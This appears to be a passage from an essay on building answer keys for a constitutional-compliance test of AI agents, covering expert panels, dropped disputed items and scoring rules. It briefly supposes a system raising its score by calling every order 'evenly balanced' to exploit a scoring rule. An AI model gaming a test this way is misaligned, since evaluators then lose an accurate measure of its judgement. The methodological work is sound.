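To test whether seeing the vote counts pushes experts toward the majority, the testers could show everyone the arguments but show the counts to only half the experts, chosen at random. If that half joins the majority more often than the other half, the counts are the cause. Another group could vote again without seeing either, which would show how much experts change their answers just from having more time. As with the party-swapped items, the testers would have to combine the results from many items.

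Hiding the counts gives more influence to whoever summarises the arguments. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, point out that an organiser's framing affects how panellists see each other's views. One safeguard is to let an expert from each side correct the summary of that side's case before it goes out. Speed and Metwally used an AI model to help prepare material for their panels. That would be risky for a constitutional test, because a model that helped shape the experts' answers might have an advantage when testers later score it against those answers.

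Testers also need to track who leaves. If the Treasury vote is fourteen to six and three of the six dissenters drop out, the majority rises from 70 to 82 per cent without anyone changing their mind. In the three medical surveys, between 9 and 31 per cent of participants left after the first round. Testers can guard against this by reporting the result both with and without the last votes of those who left.

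### When to stop

One option is to keep polling until the experts reach the threshold. This is biased towards agreement, because only the items that fall short are polled again. Over enough rounds, it also gives an advantage to the more patient side.

The alternative is to stop when the answers are stable, meaning that few experts are still changing them. In *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, Holey, Feeley and colleagues examined whether trends over three rounds could show when a panel had reached consensus or stability. Under the stability rule, a vote that stays at fourteen to six is a final result, because the experts have seen each other's arguments and still disagree.

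*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) used stable ratings as the criterion for ending the rounds, to avoid forcing a consensus. Thirteen experts rated statements about how to measure privacy in artificial datasets that imitate real people's records. The ratings were stable after three rounds, and nobody dropped out. The experts agreed with ten of the eleven statements. They also agreed that they were uncertain about the other one, which proposed a numerical benchmark for a privacy measure.

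The test for stability was lenient, though. Pilgram and colleagues treated a statement as stable if they found no statistically significant change between two rounds, after correcting for testing several statements at once. If that correction covered all eleven statements, at least nine of the thirteen experts would have had to move in the same direction for the test to detect a change. With votes, a simpler rule would be to stop when no more than one expert in twenty has switched, with a maximum of three rounds set in advance.

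### Do more rounds make the answers more accurate?

Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions with known answers, so Dalkey asked students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate facts they were unlikely to know, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students then saw their group's median and the range of the middle half of its answers, and answered again. The median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and it stayed the same on 80. When groups answered again without feedback, they did no better, so the gain probably didn't come from rethinking alone.

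The students moved much more strongly towards the median than towards the truth, and Dalkey concluded that they had converged too much. Close agreement was a fairly good sign of accuracy in the first round but a worse one in the second, because some of the agreement came from people copying the median. This is another reason for a constitutional test to report how far the experts agreed before they saw each other's answers.

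Dalkey partly explained the gain. Students who kept their first answers tended to have been more accurate from the start, so the group improved when the others moved towards them. On the Treasury item, the experts who refuse to move might know the most about spending law, or they might be the most committed to a theory of presidential power. The testers can't tell which, because they have no known answer to check the experts against.

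Surprisingly, sharing reasons didn't make the students more accurate. But when students estimated the number of telephones in Africa, their reasons were mostly more guesses, and Dalkey noted that no experiment had fed back hard information. An expert who points to an overlooked clause in a statute gives the others something they can check, so legal arguments might help more than the students' reasons did. Nobody seems to have tested this on constitutional questions.

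In 1999 the forecasting researchers Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies comparing Delphi groups with the pooled answers of people who had not interacted. Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. But a procedure can make people change their minds more often without improving their answers. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reports a forecasting experiment in which group size affected how likely people were to change their opinions, but not how much they improved.

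The best-known attack on the method came from within RAND. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted researchers to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires. His book *Delphi Critique* followed in 1975. He objected that organisers chose experts in ways others could not replicate, that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laypeople's, and that reports presented raw opinion as systematic prediction.

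Defenders replied in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were poor but argued that this did not make the method unsound. Joseph Coates saw Delphi as a last resort for problems too complex for any adequate model, so he considered comparisons with rigorous science irrelevant.

Both replies are reasonable, but they don't justify using Delphi to set an answer key. A planner can treat a Delphi forecast as one opinion among several, whereas a testing body would use the panel's answer to mark an AI system wrong, which requires better evidence. Sackman's complaint about replication suggests how to get some. The testers can give the same items to two separate panels and see how often they produce the same reference answer. If the panels often disagree, extra rounds within each one have probably hidden how unreliable its answers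 are.

### Setting out the disagreement

RAND's researchers noticed early that experts' opinions sometimes clustered around two values, as though the experts belonged to two schools of thought. In 1970 the information scientist Murray Turoff proposed a version for such cases, called the policy Delphi. It aims to bring out the strongest opposing positions instead of merging them. Panellists propose positions and arguments, rate how important and how sound each one is, and then respond to the ratings.

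On the Treasury order, one side might argue that Congress's power over spending is worthless if a president can let the money expire. The other might argue that the Constitution leaves the president some discretion in an emergency, and that Congress can respond by changing the statute. Experts on both sides might rate the second argument as serious even though most of them reject it. The testers would learn that the dispute is about emergency power, not the facts, which a vote of fourteen to six wouldn't show.

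A policy Delphi does not produce a reference answer, so testers would probably need a conventional Delphi as well. A conventional round is good at finding missing facts and misread questions. Once the drafter has fixed those, another round aimed at consensus mostly pressures the minority to agree. If the experts still disagree because they read the Constitution differently, that round would be better spent recording each side's best case. Dalkey mentions some evidence that feedback produces little convergence when people are expressing personal values, so a split over constitutional theory may well survive another round aimed at consensus.

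International lawyers did something similar on a large scale in the Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, which sets out how existing international law applies to cyber warfare. About twenty experts, led by the American law professor Michael Schmitt, met over three years to write it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. It has 95 short rules, each followed by a commentary. The experts had to agree unanimously on the text of each rule, but they recorded their disagreements about its meaning in the commentary.

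Under one rule, a country may defend itself against a cyber operation whose scale and effects make it an armed attack. All the experts accepted this rule, but they disagreed about a cyber operation that crashes a major stock exchange. Some doubted that financial loss alone could make it an armed attack, while others thought the catastrophic consequences could.

The Tallinn Manual is an encouraging precedent for recording disagreement. But its experts agreed on the rule and split on the case, so panels are likely to find it harder to agree on constitutional tests, which consist of cases. The Tallinn experts also met in person, so the manual is not a Delphi study, and its unanimity may partly reflect the influence of a forceful colleague.

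### Discussion and arbitration in recent research

*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) used several rounds to narrow disagreements among experts without requiring them to agree. Five professional software engineers ranked eight short pieces of code by how hard each was to understand. They first worked alone and explained their rankings. In the second round, they saw anonymous summaries and a list of the points they disagreed on. In the third, they argued about those points in an anonymous online forum, where the moderator could ask them to explain themselves but could not comment on their judgements.

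In the first round, the engineers directly contradicted each other about which piece of code was harder in 13 of the 28 pairs that the eight pieces make. That number fell to 10 in the second round and to 4 after the discussion. Arvan and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't say how much of the drop came from persuasion and how much from conformity. But a constitutional panel could easily use the same kind of list of disagreements. The experts could then discuss whether the emergency statute covers unspent money, which is more productive than discussing why six of them disagree with the rest.

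Speed and Metwally add a useful category, "conditional consensus", for cases where experts give different ratings but agree on the conditions under which each would be right. The drafter can then split the item in two, as she could after a joint statement by paired scholars. In Speed and Metwally's study, the organiser decided which disagreements counted as conditional. In a constitutional test, the experts should confirm that a disagreement is conditional by voting on the two new items themselves.

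Other researchers let a senior expert make the final decision. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could predict what fictional characters would do, given the characters' memories. For each situation, three researchers independently compared three possible responses written by AI models. A response went straight into the answer key only if all three researchers chose it and thought it needed no changes. Otherwise, a senior professor chose, edited or rewrote a response, or discarded the case.

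The team kept 673 cases and discarded 31, a retention rate of 96 per cent. Only about a third of the kept cases passed without going to the professor for arbitration, so the high rate reflects the professor's power to settle disagreements more than how often the researchers agreed. Some of those disagreements were only about wording, since a request for a small edit was enough to send a case to arbitration.

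Three new experts mostly agreed with the resulting key when they answered a sample of 176 finished questions without seeing it. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 questions, and two of the three did on the other 19. However, they chose from four finished responses, and the team had already excluded wrong options that were too similar to the right one. The experts also had a detailed specification to consult, because the designers had written each character's personality themselves.

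Nobody has written a specification like that for the president's emergency powers. If a panel splits ten to ten on the Treasury order and a distinguished professor breaks the tie, the reference answer is just that professor's opinion. An arbitrator would be more useful for decisions that don't determine the answer, such as judging whether a hypothetical is missing a fact or whether two experts are using the same word differently. Even then, the arbitrator should not see the votes, because someone who knows an item is one vote short could settle it by choosing which fact to add.

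## What happens to the test when disputed cases are dropped

If the panel still splits ten to ten on the Treasury order after the last round of voting, the simplest solution is to drop the item. Benchmark designers in other fields sometimes do this deliberately. As Guha and colleagues explain in their 2024 chapter, if people reasonably disagree about an answer, there is no firm truth to mark a model against. But the remaining items are then a skewed sample of those the drafter wrote.

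### Why the surviving items are easier

Suppose the drafter has also written an item in which a president orders an AI agent to cancel the next congressional election. Nearly every expert calls that order unconstitutional, so the item stays in the test, while the item about the Treasury order is dropped. AI systems learn much of their law from lawyers' writing. Lawyers overwhelmingly agree about cancelling elections, but they have published arguments on both sides of disputes like the Treasury order. Dropping the Treasury item would therefore raise most systems' scores without any system having improved.

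High scores on an easy test can mislead buyers. Paxton AI, a legal software company, announced that its product had scored more than 94 per cent on a test of how later cases treat earlier ones. According to Guha and colleagues' 2026 article, the test covered only whether one case had explicitly overruled another, and simple programs that just check which words appear get nearly every question right.

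An item can be hard without being disputed. Specialists in federal spending may all know the 45-day limit on holding back money that the president has asked Congress to cancel, while most other lawyers have never heard of it. A panel of these specialists would keep an item about the limit, but a panel of general constitutional scholars might drop it because many of them would be guessing and their answers would differ.

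Drafters can make the test even easier. If the testers pay for each case they keep, or if a drafter gets tired of seeing her work thrown away, she will learn to write cases the panel is unlikely to dispute, such as ones about cancelled elections.

### Which subjects lose the most items

Dropping disputed items also changes the test's mix of subjects, unless the disputes are spread evenly across them. In an invented example, a drafter writes 25 items on each of four subjects.

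| Subject | Items drafted | Items kept | Retention rate | Share of final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and terms of office | 25 | 21 | 84% | 35% |
| Speech and religion | 25 | 18 | 72% | 30% |
| Emergency powers | 25 | 12 | 48% | 20% |
| Removal of officials | 25 | 9 | 36% | 15% |
| All subjects | 100 | 60 | 60% | 100% |

Cases on emergency powers and the president's power to remove officials made up half of the drafts but only 35 per cent of the final test. A drop like this is plausible because the Constitution sets the president's term at four years but says little about emergencies and, apart from impeachment, nothing about how executive officials lose their jobs.

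Misuse of AI could do a lot of damage in both areas. An AI agent that manages an agency's user accounts could lock out an inspector within seconds of an unlawful dismissal, and one that makes its payments could redirect money as soon as the president declares an emergency.

Nobody seems to have measured whether constitutional experts split more often on these subjects than on others. The Bright Line Watch survey suggests that they might, because legal conservatives and legal liberals differed widely on its question about executive power, though that question was not about a particular case.

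Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 online posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. In the test portion, they disagreed about 68 per cent of the offensive posts, 51 per cent of the hateful posts and 36 per cent of the normal posts. By those counts, dropping every disputed post would cut the share of offensive posts in the test from 28 to 18 per cent.

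Judges' disagreements also follow a pattern. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu et al., 2024) examined split decisions at the European Court of Human Rights. Votes were more evenly divided when the accused country was more democratic and when the court regarded the applicant as vulnerable.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) provides a counterexample. It analysed 29,511 cases in which doctors had judged whether an AI system's answer met a medical standard. The doctors disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the cases, but none of the 300 pairwise comparisons between medical specialties showed a reliable difference in how often they disagreed.

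The same study suggests that testers could fix some disputed items instead of dropping them. Doctors disagreed on 28 per cent of cases in which the conversation left out information or was ambiguous, compared with 13 per cent of cases with no such uncertainty. Where the medicine itself was uncertain but nothing was missing, the figure was also 13 per cent. If constitutional experts behave in the same way, adding facts could resolve many of the disputes. But constitutional experts also disagree about how to interpret the law, and more facts won't resolve those disagreements.

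### Two AI systems that change places

Suppose the testers give all 100 items to two AI systems. The 40 disputed items have no reference answer, so the testers use the panel's majority answer.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority on the 60 agreed items | 95% | 94% |
| Matches the majority on the 40 disputed items | 60% | 80% |
| Matches the majority on all 100 items | 81% | 88.4% |

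System A scores 95% on the 60 undisputed items and 60% on the 40 disputed ones, or 81% overall. System B scores 94% and 80%, or 88.4% overall. B therefore leads by 7.4 points on the full test, but A leads by one point if the testers drop the disputed items.

A's lead on the surviving items is less than one item out of 60, so a careful reader would call the result a tie. But an agency that went only by the higher score would buy A.

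This example relies on a narrow majority, which makes a poor answer key. If the profession splits 60 to 40 on a question, a panel of twenty drawn at random will back the less popular answer 13 per cent of the time and tie another 12 per cent. B may also have matched the majority because its answers lean the same way politically as the panel's. Each item has only two permitted answers, so a system that disagrees with the majority agrees with the minority. If the testers scored the disputed items by the minority's answers, A would get 16 of the 40 right and B only 8, and A would lead by 73 to 64.4 overall.

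The majority doesn't have to be right very often for B to come out ahead. If each system is as likely to match the majority when the majority is wrong as when it is right, B has more correct answers in total, on average, as long as the majority is right on at least 22 of the 40 disputed items. But without official answers, the testers can't tell whether the majority is right that often. They can conclude that the two systems differ a great deal on disputed items and that dropping those items hides the difference, but not that B is better at law.

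### Filtering by agreement in GPQA and HealthBench

The best-known test that uses expert agreement as a filter is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Experts wrote the questions, and two other experts in the same field tried to answer each one. According to a post on NYU's website by one of GPQA's creators, the other experts chose the writer's answer 65 per cent of the time across the full set. In a quarter of the cases where they chose a different answer, they later described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74 per cent.

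The Diamond subset includes a question only if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. It contains 198 of the 546 questions, or 36 per cent. Rein and colleagues reported that experts' accuracy on it was about 81 per cent. Some of the rise from 65 per cent is automatic, because the same experts' answers were used to select the questions.

Yet Diamond was no easier for the AI systems of the time. GPT-4 scored about 39 per cent on both the full set and the subset. This is probably because GPQA used the agreement rule to remove doubtful questions and a second rule to remove easy ones. The second rule required that most skilled non-experts got the question wrong, even though they could search the web. Constitutional testers could copy the second rule by giving the surviving items to lawyers from other fields and keeping those that many of them get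 wrong. The test would then be difficult, though it would lean towards technical rules, such as the 45-day limit.

Diamond has since become too easy for the best systems. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra's 96.3 per cent as the top score, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". A statistical check in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions as probably having the wrong answer in the key, so a better system could hardly score higher.

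HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, is a closer parallel to the two invented systems. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 doctors wrote 48,562 marking criteria for its 5,000 conversations. A subset called HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two doctors validated. OpenAI published these scores, in per cent, when it released GPT-5 in 2025.

| Model | Full HealthBench | HealthBench Consensus |
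|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 67.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 64.1 | 96.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 main | 54.3 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 50.1 | 91.8 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 88.7 |

The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 35 points on the full test to 8 on Consensus. GPT-5 thinking mini also overtakes the larger GPT-5 thinking, and GPT-5 main overtakes o3.

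The two tests also differ in the kind of criteria they use. *MeditronFO* (2026) points out that Consensus keeps only general criteria, which apply to many conversations, and leaves out the ones that doctors wrote for a particular conversation. General criteria may be easier to meet whether or not doctors agree on them. The MeditronFO team also had a different AI model grade the answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the Consensus score came out 6.4 points below the one OpenAI had reported. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst models in the table, so the choice of grader can easily change the models' ranking.

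Doctors can also agree on a standard but disagree about how to apply it. The cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed all used Consensus criteria, which other doctors had already validated, yet the doctors applying them disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the cases. A constitutional panel could likewise agree that a president must respect Congress's control of spending and still split over the Treasury order.

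Models can still improve on HealthBench as a whole. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which uses 610 of its mental-health conversations, the five best models scored between 61 and 63 per cent, and about 40 per cent on a harder subset. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* says that OpenAI still uses HealthBench, together with a newer test for clinicians. On Consensus, however, OpenAI's models already scored above 94 per cent in 2025.

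### Accuracy on agreed and disputed items

Muhumuza and colleagues trained three small language models to classify the HateXplain posts, and compared their accuracy on agreed and disputed posts. The first model, trained on the majority's label for each post, matched that label on 80.1 per cent of the agreed posts and 57.9 per cent of the disputed ones. The third was trained to imitate each crowdworker separately, and its results were then averaged. It scored 82.6 per cent on the agreed posts, the highest of the three, and 54.5 per cent on the disputed ones, the lowest.

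If the test had contained only agreed posts, the third model would have led the first by 2.5 points. On all the posts, it trailed by 68.8 to 69.1 per cent. The disputed posts have the same weakness as the 40 disputed constitutional items, since two crowdworkers out of three are enough to set the answer. The answer key may therefore be wrong on some posts where the models were marked wrong.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found a similar effect when it compared automatic scores for the style of each response with ratings from five people. The correlation between human and automatic scores rose from 0.52 where the raters agreed least to 0.88 where all five agreed. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) also found that AI models were better at judging the political position of unambiguous arguments.

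The European human rights cases are the closest to constitutional law. Xu and colleagues trained a small language model on the court's older cases and had it predict, from the facts, which of the alleged violations the court would find in newer ones. It scored 69.3 out of 100 where the judges were unanimous and 53.7 where they split. (The score, called F1, balances missed violations against false alarms.)

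But only 112 of the 1,575 alleged violations in the test had split the judges, so dropping them would have raised the overall score only from 68.0 to 69.3. If 40 per cent had split the judges, the same gap between scores on disputed and undisputed cases would have raised it by about six points. Readers therefore need to know the share of items kept to judge how much dropping the rest has inflated a score. The models in this study and the HateXplain study were far weaker than today's, so the gap for a current system may be quite different.

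### Why decided cases have the opposite bias

Tests built from real court rulings tend to contain too many close cases, because people usually settle the predictable ones. George Priest and Benjamin Klein set out the economics in 1984. Suppose a plaintiff sues for $100,000, and a trial would cost the two sides $30,000 more in total than a settlement. If both sides think she has a 95 per cent chance of winning, they can settle for around $95,000 and save the cost of the trial. In a simple version of the model, they go to trial only if:

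(plaintiff's estimate of her chances − defendant's estimate of her chances) × amount at stake > extra cost of a trial

Here the plaintiff has to be more optimistic than the defendant by over 30 percentage points. Gaps that large are rare in one-sided cases but more common in close ones, because a small misjudgement of the facts can then change who seems likely to win. If both sides have equal stakes, Priest and Klein's model predicts that plaintiffs will win about half of the cases that reach judgment. They expected a different win rate when one side has more to lose, such as a company that fears hundreds of similar lawsuits.

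Guha and colleagues note that even after a case reaches court, judges are less likely to write an opinion if the answer is obvious. A test drawn from published opinions will therefore have a smaller share of easy questions than lawyers meet in practice, whereas a panel that drops disputed hypotheticals increases the share of easy questions in its test.

Dropping disputed cases makes it harder to check whether a system has memorised its answers. Testers might compare its score on cases that courts have already decided with its score on invented ones, and suspect memorisation if the first is higher. But the invented cases that remain are easier on average. If memorisation adds ten points to a system's score on the decided cases and their greater difficulty takes ten away, the two scores will match and the testers will miss the memorisation.

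Judges can still agree on a case that was uncertain for the parties. At the European Court of Human Rights, the judges were unanimous on about 93 per cent of the alleged violations that Xu and colleagues studied. In about 60 per cent of the split votes in its seven-judge chambers, only one judge dissented. A six-to-one vote would pass an 80 per cent agreement threshold.

### The case for dropping disputed items

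The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Easy Cases* (1985) that most constitutional questions have clear answers, and that lawyers overlook this because they study the disputes that reach court. Nobody sues over whether a 29-year-old can be president or whether a state can have three senators. If Schauer is right, a test drafter who looks for unsettled questions makes constitutional law seem much more uncertain than it is, and dropping the disputed items partly corrects this.

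A test of compliance also doesn't have to cover every legal question. A driving test checks whether people stop at red lights, and adding questions that traffic lawyers disagree about wouldn't improve it. Testers can reasonably treat the refusal of clearly unlawful orders as a minimum standard for government agents. A system that would help to cancel an election should fail the test, however it responds to the Treasury order.

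Keeping a disputed item and scoring it by majority vote would also impose one side's view. If a panel splits twelve to eight, a system that loses the point has given the same answer as eight qualified experts. Developers train their models to do well on important tests, so the twelve experts could decide how AI agents across the government treat a question that divides the legal profession. This is a strong objection to majority scoring, but testers could still keep the item and score it another way.

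Disputed items can also add a lot of noise. If the majority's answers to the 40 disputed items were no better than coin tosses, luck alone could move a system's score on the 100-item test by six points in either direction.

These are good reasons to include only agreed items in the test, but the testers could then claim only that a system recognises violations on which a politically mixed panel agrees, not that it respects the Constitution. An official who wants to misuse an AI agent will usually prefer an order that government lawyers can defend. Experts are more likely to split over such orders, so the test is more likely to leave them out.

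Dropping disputed items could also let a political movement shrink the test. Suppose almost every expert rejects a practice this year, and the test includes five items about it. If a president then adopts the practice and scholars in one camp begin to defend it, the next panel may split, and the testers will drop all five. The scholars may be sincere and even right, but the test would stop covering the practice just as the government started using it.

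### What to publish

Testers who drop disputed items should publish the retention rate for each subject. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) is a good model. The team asked two psychology experts how much responsibility or blame the characters in short stories deserved, and kept only the questions on which both gave the same answer. This left 7,639 of the 8,800 questions, or 87 per cent. The team published the counts before and after, so readers can work out that it kept 89 per cent of the questions about stories written from templates but only 83 per cent of those about stories based on real life. Among the template stories, it kept 91 per cent of the questions about general situations and 86 per cent of those about a chain of command.

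The testers should also break down the AI systems' scores by subject. Guha and colleagues describe a medical AI system that looked for collapsed lungs in X-rays. It scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.77 for the patients in the most danger, those who had not yet had a chest drain. In the invented constitutional test, only nine items about the removal of officials remain, so each is worth 11 percentage points of the score for that subject. The testers should give the number of items next to the percentage, or write more items before reporting a score for that subject.

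A retention rate is hard to interpret without the votes. A rate of 96 per cent could mean that the drafter wrote clear hypotheticals, that she wrote easy ones, or that only one reviewer looked at each item. If the testers publish the vote on every item, dropped or kept, readers can see how many items barely passed and apply a stricter threshold themselves. If the camps are large enough to keep individual votes private, the testers could also split the votes by camp, which would show whether the same experts were outvoted each time.

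Testers sometimes drop items after the AI systems have answered them. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, gave 380 questions to 21 models. Experts then reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had answered correctly. *BioEVAL* withheld 2 questions for removal and 19 for revision, scored the models on the other 359, and reported all of these numbers. Reviewing both groups was sensible, because testers who look for faults only in the items that AI systems got wrong will mostly drop items that lower the scores.

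The testers should also publish the text of the dropped items. Developers might train on them, but this would do little harm because the items no longer count towards the score. If the testers plan to rewrite and reuse some items, they can withhold the text of those and publish only their subjects and the panel's votes. Other scholars could check whether each published item was dropped because of a missing fact, which a drafter can fix, or because of a real dispute about presidential power. Anyone thinking of buying a system that scored 95 per cent could also see that the panel had dropped 16 of the 25 items about removing officials.

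## Keeping disputed cases and scoring them differently

If the panel is still split over the Treasury order, the testers can keep the item and score something other than a match with a single reference answer.

### Partial credit for minority answers

Medical schools already have a test for questions on which experienced doctors disagree. In a script concordance test, a student reads a short case with a possible diagnosis, learns one new fact, and then rates the diagnosis from −2 (very unlikely) to +2 (very likely), where 0 means that the fact makes no difference. A panel of doctors takes the same test, and their votes set the marks. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, give the usual rule:

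Credit for an answer = number of experts who chose it / number who chose the most popular answer

Suppose ten scholars choose among three permitted answers on the Treasury order. Six choose "unconstitutional", three choose "constitutional", and one chooses "constitutional only if the president has notified Congress". These answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points. If three items had this split, and a system gave the most popular answer on one, the second most popular on another and the least popular on the third, it would score 1.67 out of 3, or 56 per cent.

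This is fairer than majority scoring to a system that gives the same answer as three qualified scholars. It may also make the test more informative. Fournier and colleagues report that questions on which the panel's answers vary measure an examinee's experience better than questions on which the panel agrees. But they treat very wide disagreement as noise, so even a test designed for uncertainty would probably leave out a case that split the panel ten to ten.

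On a yes-or-no item, a ten-ten vote gives both answers full credit, so a system that guesses at random gets full marks. An eleven-nine vote gives the less popular answer 0.82 of full credit. Forty items like these would raise almost every system's score but do little to separate good systems from bad ones.

The credit also depends on who sits on the panel. If seventeen legal liberals and three legal conservatives vote by camp, the conservative answer earns 0.18. If the testers had reserved ten seats for each camp, the same answer would earn 1.

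The usual scoring rule is very crude with small panels. If three experts split two to one, the lone expert's answer earns half credit, and if they give three different answers, all three earn full credit. Fournier and colleagues cite research that found important exams need 15 panel members, with little gain beyond 20. *ER-Reason* (2025), a test of AI systems in emergency medicine, reports using only three doctors because the work took so much time and expertise.

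### How language models did, and a flaw in the scoring

In a 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI*, McCoy and colleagues gave ten language models 750 script concordance questions and compared them with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). According to PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8 per cent, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1 per cent. The models matched or beat the students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

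The models also chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) suggests that training models to reason step by step may encourage them to commit too early. The evidence is mixed, since o3 is a reasoning model and ranked first. All of these models are well behind today's.

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, argued that the usual rule for marking these tests is illogical and rewards people for avoiding the ends of the scale. They reanalysed an earlier test and found that an examinee who chose the midpoint on every question would have beaten most of the people who had used the scale properly. They concluded that they could not recommend this kind of scoring.

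Examples of both problems are easy to construct. Suppose six experts choose +2, three choose −2 and one chooses 0. An examinee who answers −2 gives the opposite answer to the majority and earns 0.5, while one who answers +1 nearly agrees with the majority and earns nothing.

For the midpoint problem, take two questions with ten experts each:

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
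| Votes on question 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Votes on question 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Average credit for always giving this answer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Someone who always answers 0 gets 60 per cent without reading either question. A system could do the same on a constitutional test by calling every order "evenly balanced".

If extreme answers earn less on average, the 2025 study may exaggerate the gap between models and doctors, because models that favour such answers lose marks for their style of answering as well as for any bad reasoning. Lineberry and colleagues recommend a three-point scale, according to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*. That would remove the difference between strong and mild answers, though a cautious system could still keep choosing the middle option.

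### Matching the spread of expert opinion

Testers could instead compare the whole spread of the experts' votes with the spread of the system's answers. They can get the system's spread by asking it for probabilities, or by putting the same question to it many times. A simple measure of the gap is:

Distance = ½ × the sum, over all permitted answers, of |system's share − panel's share|

The distance is 0 if the two spreads are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose twelve of twenty experts call the Treasury order unconstitutional, and a system does so in 90 of 100 runs. The distance is then ½ × (|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|), or 0.3.

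*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgements of 15 language models with those of members of the public on 138 hypothetical insurance disputes. About 30 people judged each dispute. In one, a policy covers damage from water that escapes from an "internal source". A sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17 per cent of people thought the policy covered this, but GPT-4 leaned heavily towards "covered".

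The researchers took the difference between the probabilities that each model gave to "covered" and "not covered" as its next word, and checked how well it tracked the share of people who said "covered". GPT-4's difference tracked it best, accounting for 60 per cent of the variation. With the most favourable cutoff, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority's view in 83 per cent of the disputes, whereas always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61 per cent.

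The models' answers depended heavily on wording. Each model got every dispute in nine versions that asked the same thing, for example with "no or yes" in place of "yes or no". Models gave the same answer to all nine versions in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. A current system would probably be more consistent, because some versions had double negatives that would confuse people too, and most of the models were small or old. Still, testers who want a system's spread of answers should average over several wordings, or they may measure its reaction to one particular wording.

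Purushothama and colleagues studied ordinary meaning, which is how an ordinary speaker would understand a word in a contract. On that question, people's understanding is the fact a court wants to know. A constitutional panel's votes are only evidence about the law, so an AI could match the spread of votes without judging well.

Under the distance measure, careful judgement can score worse than a coin toss. If the panel splits 60 to 40 in favour of calling the order unconstitutional, a coin toss has a distance of only 0.1. An expert who has thought hard about the order has a distance of 0.4 if they always call it unconstitutional and 0.6 if they always call it constitutional. The coin toss scores better than all twenty panel members because the split comes from disagreement between them, and each of them is fairly consistent. An AI agent that matched the panel perfectly would withhold the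 money at random, four times in ten.

A better use of the measure is to ask the system to forecast how twenty constitutional scholars would vote. If twelve of them vote "unconstitutional" and the system forecasts 65 per cent, its distance is 0.05, and it can still give a firm answer of its own. But a panel of twenty gives only a rough estimate of the profession's view. With that vote, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of the profession that would answer "unconstitutional" runs from 36 to 81 per cent, so testers would need many items to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one.

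Testers also can't get a realistic spread of answers by polling several AI systems. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared 26 AI graders with three human examiners on essays from the Thai bar exam. On the contested answers, one examiner gave 1 or 2 marks and the other two gave between 6 and 8. A panel of the AI graders would have made this two-to-one split look almost unanimous, because 22 of them leaned towards the pair, 3 fell in between, and only 1 came near the lone examiner, though it didn't consistently mark as low.

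### Arguing both sides

A good government lawyer who receives the Treasury order would say that the law is disputed and set out the best argument for each side. Testers can ask an AI system to do the same.

*CourtReasoner* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing test. It took 50 cases from published US court opinions, removed the court's reasoning, and had AI research tools write the missing analysis. The tools were given the facts, a legal question and a side to argue, which was sometimes the side that had won and sometimes the side that had lost. Lawyers and paralegals marked each analysis from 0 to 4 on three things: whether the cited cases were relevant, whether the analysis correctly identified the conditions for applying them, and whether its arguments were valid.

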